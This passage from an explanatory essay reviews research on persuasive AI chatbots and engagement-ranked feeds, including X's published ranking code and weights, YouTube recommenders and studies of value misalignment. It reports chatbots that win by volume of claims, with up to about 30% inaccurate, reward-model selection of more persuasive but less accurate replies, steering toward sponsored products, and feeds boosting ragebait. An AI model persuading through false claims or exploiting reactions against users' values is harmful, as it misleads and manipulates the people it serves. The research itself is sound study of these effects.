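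AI chatbots allow a better test, because researchers can randomly vary what information a chatbot gets about each user. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that ran on one of 19 language models. The chatbot tried to move participants towards a position the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

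For some participants, the researchers told the model the person's initial rating and the reasons the person had given for it. Some of the personalised versions also used nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Averaged over all the methods, this information made the models 0.43 percentage points more persuasive. No method in any of the studies added more than one point. Other changes did more:

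| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect on belief (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The comparison of strategies bears even more directly on whether persuasion depends on knowing people's values. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and an exchange of personal stories. Models told to use either strategy did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

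Giving a model a short profile of the participant made it only slightly more persuasive in the study, but this doesn't show that understanding people is unimportant. Every model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and even a model without a profile could read what the participant typed and respond to it. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, though the experiment doesn't show how much of this came from adapting to the person and how much from having more time to argue.

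*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes the evidence on personalisation as mixed and cites a study of short online debates in which an AI with information about its opponents changed their minds more often than human debaters did. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the information, because an AI without it might have beaten the humans too. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made a decision in a fictional scenario while an AI assistant argued against the experts' recommendation. The results suggest that people are more likely to follow the assistant than the experts, even when the assistant doesn't tailor its arguments to them.

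Personal information might matter more over months of use than in a single conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a long-running trial by Kirk and colleagues in which some chatbots had access to the user's earlier conversations. This access didn't make the chatbots more appealing or change people's social and emotional health, but users came to see them more as friends than as tools. People may later give more weight to advice from a friend, an effect that a single debate about policy wouldn't show.

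### Persuasion by volume

If the models didn't succeed by knowing the person, the best candidate explanation is the quantity of argument they produced. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this explanation by having AI compete with people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). AI moved participants 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary online workers did, and 5.6 points further than the top performers in a persuasion tournament. It also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

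The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached the debaters on the AI's methods, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. When they also limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, the lead disappeared, and the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

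Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

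Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more. People may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or each claim may persuade them a little more. A persuader who makes 37 claims may also be more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular listener, in which case making many claims would partly substitute for knowing that person.

The effect extended to donations. Participants talked with either an AI or a professional fundraiser whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Sales may work similarly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose one of five books. Random choice would have led 20% to pick a sponsored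 book, but the actual share ranged from 22% to 61% depending on the experimental condition.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. These studies also don't show that the AI moved people against their values, since people persuaded by a good argument may be glad to have heard it. Persuasion is harder to defend on those grounds when it relies on false claims, and in the 2025 experiments, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combination of methods, compared with 16% on average.

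### A system that writes its own versions

At Upworthy, people wrote the headlines and used test results to help choose between them. Hackenburg and colleagues automated both the writing and the choosing in the 2025 experiments. They trained a reward model, a program that scores possible outputs, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. The reward model was a local model of reaction, trained to predict the response to the next message and not whether the person would later be glad to have changed their mind.

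With this addition, the persuasive effect of a small, downloadable language model rose from about 6 percentage points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The share of accurate claims fell by about two points among the downloadable models that used the method. The method didn't need a human writer to suggest replies, but it still relied on the knowledge such a writer would have brought. The language model had absorbed that knowledge from human writing, including a great deal about what people care about and find convincing.

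The method helped the leading commercial models much less, adding an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar, leaving the reward model little to choose between.

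## What does an engagement-driven feed compute, and does it represent what users value?

Upworthy had to invent good headlines, but the operator of a feed gets millions of posts a day from its users. Its software has to pick the few dozen that a particular person is most likely to react to. How this works is unusually clear at X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of its code. It first did so in 2023, then released a rebuilt version in January 2026 and expanded it in May and August.

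### From a request to a feed

When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the software loads a record of the person's recent likes, replies, shares and blocks, and a list of the accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources, described in the documentation for the May version (X, 2026). A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the person follows, and another called Phoenix searches posts by everyone else.

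Phoenix uses two neural networks to search for posts. One turns the user's record into an embedding u, a list of numbers that summarises it, and the other turns each post into an embedding v of the same length. The software multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results, u·v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, then keeps the posts with the highest totals. This sum is quick enough to compute that the software can search a huge collection without running a larger model on every post.

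A few thousand posts reach this stage, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the August code. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, posts from accounts they have blocked, and posts containing words they have muted.

A larger network then uses the person's past actions to estimate how likely they are to react to each remaining post in various ways. It is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. X's engineers prevent it from comparing candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on the others in the batch. The May documentation lists 15 reactions, from liking a post to reporting it. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August code, including how many seconds the person will spend looking at the post.

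The software combines the estimates in a weighted sum:

score(*a*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> P(*i* | *x*, *a*)

Here *x* is the user's record, *a* is the post, *i* is a reaction such as a like, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight X gives that reaction. Each P is a local model of a reaction, so the ranking system is essentially a set of these models and a list of weights.

Several fixed rules then change the score. Posts from accounts the person doesn't follow lose a quarter of it. A post keeps 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5<sup>k</sup> of its score if *k* posts by the same author rank higher, so an author's second post keeps 62.5% and the third keeps 43.75%. Another rule can lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and another spreads out similar posts. The software keeps the top 50, drops any that fail checks for spam, violence and similar problems, and shows 35. It stores scored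 posts for three minutes, so a quick refresh may reuse old predictions.

### What the weights mean

Suppose a like is worth 1 and a reply is worth 10 (weights made up for illustration). A user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 2% and 3%.

| | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 0.20 |
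| Post B | 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 | 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 | 0.32 |

Post B ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like post A. Post A would rank first if the reply weight were below 4. The predictions would be the same either way, so the company's choice of weight determines which post the user sees first.

The formula also gives a grateful reply and an angry one the same weight. Ziv Epstein, who studied X's feed, told 404 Media that the feed's content departs from people's values in the posts they reply to (*X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*). A weight on negative reactions can partly correct for this. If the user also had a 1% chance of marking post B "not interested", and that reaction had a weight of −20, post B's score would fall to 0.12 and post A would rank higher.

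X kept its actual weights to itself in January, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports, and published them on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists these among others:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
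| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X's weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will react, not the number of people who have already reacted. Some readers divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction to the code the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.005.

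A weight therefore reflects how rare a reaction is as well as how much the company wants it. According to Twitter's notes on its 2023 model, staff first set the weights so that each reaction contributed about equally to the average score, then later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. A copied link has forty times the weight of a like in the list, but this doesn't mean that X values it forty times as much.

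Changes in the weights are more informative. Likes and reposts had the same weights in the 2023 list, which Social Media Today reproduces, as they do now: 0.5 and 1. But a reply was worth 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with was worth 75. The August code gives an ordinary reply only 5, but adds 15 if the post is original and its author and the user follow each other. This addition lifts a friend's post mainly when the model predicts that the user will reply, so, as JOPR points out, it isn't a general bonus for friends.

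X has also started to count how long people look at a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the apparent absence of such a measure in 2023, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. The 2023 formula did, however, give a weight of 10 to opening a conversation and staying for at least two minutes. The August version adds 0.004 for every second of predicted viewing, whether or not the user clicks. If the prediction is added in plain seconds, ten seconds add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like.

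Nobody outside X can confirm that the company runs the code it has published, as several readers pointed out in comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Staff can also change the weights without reinstalling the software, because the weights are settings in the May code, according to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026).

### From hand-built features to a learned history

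The 2023 system made its predictions from features, which are measurements that engineers think will be useful. Twitter's engineers wrote at the time that the ranking network had about 48 million parameters and used thousands of features. One feature came from a separate model of how likely two users were to interact, and others came from groups of users with similar interests. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* noted that outsiders couldn't reproduce the feed because parts of Twitter's release were incomplete without the trained models and data.

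X says that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its 2026 system. The transformer receives a sequence of the user's past actions and learns which patterns predict the next one. For example, an engineer no longer has to guess that people who reply late at night behave differently from people who reply at lunch, because training can find that difference if it is present in the data and improves the predictions.

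The claim is narrower than it may sound. X's staff still choose the weights, the penalty for strangers' posts and the bonus for mutual follows. The software still collects extra information about users, including the topics they follow and the people they have in common. DEV Community's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes a step that attaches a guess at the viewer's gender, with a confidence score.

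According to the documentation, the ranking model learns from sequences of engagement, and engineers adapted its transformer code from Grok-1, an early version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The model looks up embeddings for users and posts in a table. It does not appear to read posts and consider how the user would respond, as a chatbot might. A separate service called Grox examines what posts contain, for purposes such as detecting spam and sorting posts by category.

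This makes X's ranker a better example of shallow steering than the persuasive chatbots in the previous section. Those chatbots had already learned from human writing, while a ranker like the one X describes can start with little more than a record of who reacted to what.

It is also harder to inspect. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by Gregor Wiedemann for the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, calls the new code less transparent than it may first appear, because a transformer now controls the selection. A reader can find a rule favouring certain accounts if engineers wrote it into the code, but not if the network learned the same preference from data.

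### Watch time and "meaningful" interactions

Platforms have a history of changing what they optimise when the previous target produced bad results, and X's weights are part of that history. YouTube originally favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it moved towards watch time.

Covington, Adams and Sargin explained how this worked in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). Their system first narrowed millions of videos to hundreds, as X's does with posts, and then ranked those by expected watch time. The ranking model was a form of logistic regression, which normally estimates the odds of a click. In training, Covington and colleagues counted each unclicked video once and each clicked video in proportion to the time the user spent watching it. If *N* is the number of times the system showed a video, *k* the number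 of clicks and T<sub>i</sub> the watch time after click *i*, the odds it learns are

Σ T<sub>i</sub> / (*N* − *k*)

When clicks are rare, *N* − *k* is close to *N*, so this is roughly the average watch time per showing of the video. Suppose that of 1,000 people who see a misleading thumbnail, 50 click and watch for one minute each. Of 1,000 who see an honest one, 20 click and watch for five minutes each. The misleading video gets more clicks, but the model scores it at 50/950, or about 0.05 minutes, and the honest one at 100/980, or about 0.10.

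The new target got closer to what viewers wanted, at least in cases like this one, without anyone having to describe what they valued. It also introduced new errors. A person can watch for hours and regret it, and a short video that answers a question scores lower than a long one that answers it slowly.

Facebook tried to write a value into its target more directly. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Staff turned this into a points system, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a significant comment or message thirty. The points were then multiplied according to how closely the two people were connected.

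The announced value was human connection, but the system could reward only recorded behaviour that staff took as a sign of it. A long comment earned its points whether it was a condolence or an insult. The *Washington Post* reported from the same documents that an "angry" emoji initially counted for five likes, as the other emoji did. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content, and in September 2020 the company cut the emoji's weight to zero. People at Facebook noticed a consequence they didn't want and changed the weight, which the ranking system could not have done by itself.

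### The next reaction and the long run

A system that ranks posts by the user's next reaction ignores what happens afterwards. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, can take later reactions into account. The system learns to choose actions that maximise a total such as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward after the next choice, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. Suppose video A would keep someone watching for ten minutes, after which they would leave. Video B would hold them for six minutes and lead to two more videos of five minutes each. A system that considers only the immediate reward picks A. With γ = 0.9, B scores 6 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 14.55, and the system picks B.

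Chen, Beutel and colleagues put such a system on YouTube and described it in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). It had to choose from millions of videos and learn from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. Those logs are misleading because a video the old system rarely showed had few chances to succeed. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each logged choice by π/β, where π is the new system's probability of choosing the video and β is the old system's. In live tests they added up rewards over four to ten hours. Minmin Chen later said in a talk that the launch had raised views on the site by nearly 1% and was YouTube's most successful launch in two years.

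SlateQ, a method that Ie, Jain and colleagues published in the same year, deals with a different difficulty. A recommender shows several items at once, and there are about 10²³ ways to choose ten items from a thousand. SlateQ assumes that the user picks at most one item and that the future depends only on which one they pick. The long-run value of a set *A* is then

Q(*x*, *A*) = Σ P(*a* | *x*, *A*) Q(*x*, *a*)

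which is the value of each item weighted by the chance that the user picks it. The system can learn a value for each item instead of each possible set. In a live test on YouTube, it produced more engagement than a version that considered only the immediate response.

Companies say little about how widely they use such methods now. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, is an exception. Its paper *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) reports that the company had fully launched a reinforcement learning system to make people return to the app more often. X's published formula, by contrast, scores each post by the viewer's likely near-term reactions. It doesn't estimate how showing the post will change what the viewer does next week.

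But X's staff can still optimise for the long run. They can test two sets of weights for a month and keep the one that brings more people back. The formula would still account only for the next reaction, but the company would be choosing it for how well it keeps users on the platform. How much users change in the process is a separate question, although a system that is rewarded for later engagement can in principle increase its reward by changing them.

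### Are users' values in the system?

X's published formula has no term for what a user would endorse on reflection. The system could still contain information about this, because a network may have to learn a good deal about people to predict them well.

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013) showed how much people's reactions can reveal about them. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel collected the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers, compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers, and used those numbers to predict questionnaire answers and profile details. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time, and given one gay man and one straight man, 88% of the time. Few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly about being gay, so the model relied mostly on less obvious clues, such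 as tastes in music and television.

Their predictions of life satisfaction were much weaker. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.17, compared with 0.43 for openness to experience, a personality trait. This is partly because people's answers about life satisfaction vary from one occasion to the next. Even so, a record that can be used to predict someone's politics may be of little use for predicting whether their life is going as they would like.

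An embedding in a modern recommender resembles those 100 numbers but is based on far more data. JOPR found that X keeps a learned embedding for each user in addition to their recent actions. A researcher with access to these embeddings could probably decode political or religious commitments from many of them. But the researcher would first need to know some users' commitments to learn which patterns go with them, just as Kosinski and colleagues needed the questionnaires. Decoding a trait with such labels doesn't show that the recommender uses the trait.

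Removing information about users from a recommender can show whether its recommendations depend on it. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues tested this with gender in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022). They found that a program could infer users' gender from the internal representations of a film and music recommender. They then retrained the recommender with a penalty for revealing gender. The program did much worse at guessing gender, while the recommendations became only slightly less accurate. Most of the information that revealed gender was therefore unnecessary for predicting what people would watch or hear.

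Political and moral convictions may well matter more in a feed full of arguments. Someone's view of abortion helps to predict whether they will like, answer or report a post about it, so a model trained on those reactions can predict them better by encoding something that correlates with that view. Such a system therefore has some information about values, but no public experiment has removed this information from X's full model to measure how much the predictions depend on it.

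Information about a person's convictions still differs from information about how they would endorse spending an evening. Two people could have identical records of likes, replies and viewing times, though one is glad of the time spent and the other wishes they had stopped an hour earlier. A model that sees only these records has to give both people the same embedding and the same feed. Their records may differ slightly in practice, for instance because the second person mutes more accounts, but training teaches the model to use such a difference only if it helps predict the next reaction. As with Russell's blundering chess player, behaviour alone may not show what the person wanted.

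The weights determine how the system uses the transformer's predictions. If X set the reply weight to zero, the transformer would still have the same information about each user, but the feed would no longer favour posts for the replies they were likely to provoke. In this design, the information about users and the objective for ranking posts are in separate parts of the code. They are harder to separate in a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose posts directly, because the reward shapes everything the network learns.

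The same information can therefore be used for or against a user. If the model has learned that someone cares deeply about animal cruelty, the system could show them a rescue organisation they would be glad to support, or a stranger's post defending bullfighting that is likely to draw a furious reply from them. If the system gives replies a high weight, the second post may well rank higher. The system would then be using information correlated with the person's values to get a reaction they might regret. This fits the claim that steering people doesn't require sharing their values, but not the claim that it happens without any knowledge of those values.

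Operators can also include users' judgement in what the feed optimizes for. Marking a post "not interested" on X is a more deliberate signal of what someone wants to see than pausing over a picture. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute praised the high weight X gave such feedback because it let people improve their feeds with a little effort. But this feedback covers only posts that users notice and bother to reject, so it misses those that waste their time pleasantly.

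Surveys come closer to measuring what users value, because people answer them in hindsight. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president at YouTube, wrote in a 2021 blog post that the company asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict how each viewer would have answered and uses the predictions in its recommendations.

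Technically, a model that predicts survey answers is another local model of reaction, like one that predicts clicks. But a survey answer is evidence of what the person thinks of the video afterwards, and it affects what the system shows, so YouTube's recommender represents users' values to some degree. The premise that feeds steer people without representing their values therefore doesn't fully hold for YouTube. A rating given soon after a video still falls short of considered judgement, since a viewer may give each of twenty videos five stars and later regret spending the evening on them. YouTube hasn't published how it weights predicted ratings against predicted clicks and watch time, so outsiders can't calculate how often a video that people would rate highly beats one they would merely keep watching.

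## Do engagement-driven feeds give people what they say they value?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares scrolling through a feed to eating nearly a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who takes the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment will refill it, though the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. The paper's model shows how a company could make the same mistake with a feed, even if it only wanted to make users happy.

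### Two selves and one record of behaviour

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, which they call system 1 and system 2. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The company sees how many items the user gets through, but not which self was in charge. The outcome depends on four quantities:

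- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth away from the app.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W* in lost time. Adding the two stages together gives

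session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1 (numbers made up for illustration).

| | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting (*q* = 0.875, *p* = 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 3/4) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
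| Even more moreish (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 5/6) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The company can lengthen sessions from five items to eight with content that stays interesting for longer or with content that is harder to put down. The first raises the value to the user from 5 to 8, while the second cuts it to 2. An A/B test that measured session length would show the same increase for both.

If *p* rose above 5/6, the value would be negative. The reflective self can foresee this, so the user would stop opening the app, and engagement would drop from ten items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only *p*, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. The company couldn't detect the problem in time from return visits, because the user keeps coming back as long as the value is above zero. Engagement can be a better guide when some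 content is both more moreish and more valuable, since showing more of it can help the user up to a point.

Users could try to correct the feed by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but a favourite singer's songs keep them listening for 30 minutes at a time and calm music for only 10. A system that maximises listening time will switch to calm music only if this person rejects the singer's songs more than two times out of three. Doing so is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and everyone else gets whatever keeps them listening longest. In Shirali's model, a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an additional click, makes the system much easier to steer. X's "not interested" button is roughly this kind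 of signal.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's feed showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

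The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the newest tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the newest tweets varied.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, users said they slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose. For politics, though, they preferred to see the newest tweets without any selection. The political tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side.

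Twitter's own experiments showed that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one. As in the two-selves model, engagement rose, but users got little more of what they said they wanted. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry with the algorithm's tweets, because companies keep designs that bring people back. Readers felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

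The differences in what people wanted to see are small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Comparing the algorithm with the newest tweets from followed accounts rules out the explanation that people see angry tweets just because they follow angry accounts. But it can't fully separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices, since people often discover accounts to follow through the algorithm.

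### Posts people like and posts they argue with

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's values in life rather than with their opinions of particular posts. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and measured how important 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, were to each person. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed this list of values for use across cultures. A language model then scored how strongly posts expressed each value.

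This let Epstein and colleagues rank the 19 values by their importance to a person, by how often they appeared in posts from accounts the person followed, and by how much they raised a post's chances of reaching the "For You" feed, then compare the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Posts from followed accounts matched users' own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation between users' values and the values the algorithm boosted was −0.15. The algorithm tended to choose posts about obeying rules, public safety and tradition over posts about caring for others and being dependable. Democrats rated the algorithm as less aligned with their values than Republicans did, and it was in fact less aligned with theirs, but people in both parties overestimated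 how well it matched their values.

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people did with posts:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm boosted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they often replied to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded. But in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. If the system predicts that someone will reply to posts that annoy them, it will show them more such posts, and each new reply strengthens the prediction.

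Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the study found that users engage more with content they disagree with. The correlations don't support this for likes and reposts, which made up more than 93% of the recorded engagement. A rare reaction can still have a large influence when the company weights it heavily.

The evidence that replies are responsible is only suggestive, because the study didn't randomly vary the weight on replies. Only 149 participants supplied usable records of engagement, with 961 likes, reposts and replies between them, so the correlations for replies probably rest on about 65 replies. The gap between the parties also has several possible explanations. Epstein told 404 Media that there may simply be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats may be more inclined to answer posts they disagree with. When Epstein and colleagues repeated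 the study, they again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). X's algorithm may therefore have conflicted with Democrats' values and been roughly neutral toward Republicans' values.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave better evidence about replies when he responded to the study in August 2026. According to 404 Media, he said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry, and that the company knew angry replies were spreading it. In July, X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, or about 90%. The boost is presumably the bonus for mutual follows in the August code.

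Bier's statement included no data and no definition of ragebait, and X has an obvious interest in announcing that it has solved the problem. But unlike the study, the statement describes a deliberate change to how the system treats replies, and the result. If Bier is right, X's staff removed most ragebait from people's feeds by changing how much certain replies counted, without the system needing to learn anything new about users' values.

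Another way to compare feeds with people's values is to let people build their own feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), 47 X users set a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values, from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). To score a post from the person's "For You" feed, the software multiplied each setting by how strongly the post expressed that value (0 to 6) and added up the results. It then ranked the posts by score.

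Across 188 of these feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to X's order. The average Kendall's tau, another measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see.

The method accounts for part of this result. The sliders didn't cover a post's topic, author or quality, and rankings that use different information will often disagree. The researchers also tested only whether people could tell which of two unlabelled feeds followed their settings, not whether they preferred the new feed. Participants who had moved more than one slider chose correctly 61.5% of the time. Still, one would expect a correlation near zero from a system that takes no account of these values, whereas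 a system that worked against them would tend to produce a negative correlation.

### Time people would rather not have spent

A feed could show people only posts they approve of and still take up more of their time than they want. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could also use the app to set daily limits, which took effect the next day. They got no reward for setting limits, but 89% of them did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, and they would have had no reason to pay if they always did what they had planned.

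The researchers paid other participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their usual use. They used the apps 56 minutes less a day during the three paid weeks. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes less a day than the control group, which suggests that part of the use was habit.

Allcott and colleagues combine the two results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of the time people spent on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. The first report of the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021), found that participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

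This is good evidence that the time people spend on apps overstates how much time they want to spend, but it doesn't show how much of the excess comes from the ranking. The total includes web browsers, and participants reported similar trouble with diet and exercise, which don't involve a ranking algorithm. An overused app can also still be valuable. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for the United States, while the figures they cite for the value of a single platform to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

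Such estimates of value may be misleading, because people sometimes use an app mainly because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other people kept theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then offered a deal in which all participating students at the university would deactivate their accounts together. TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. By this measure, 60% of TikTok's users and 46% of Instagram's would have been better off if the platform didn't exist.

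In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that the average student, including non-users, would have paid $43 to get TikTok off campus through a mass deactivation. When the researchers asked students why they still used the platform, the most common answer was fear of missing out. A similar experiment found that people wanted to keep maps apps, so the students weren't just expressing a general dislike of phones or technology companies. The deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of that at about 45% for Instagram. But participants who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubts about the plan probably don't explain the result.

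People can fall into this trap without lacking self-control and without a ranking algorithm. A student who opens TikTok to keep up with friends may be making a sensible choice, given that the friends are there. The company can tell from its records that the student prefers using TikTok to being left out, but not that the student would like TikTok to disappear, because nothing a user does in the app expresses that wish.

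### Are people's stated values the right standard?

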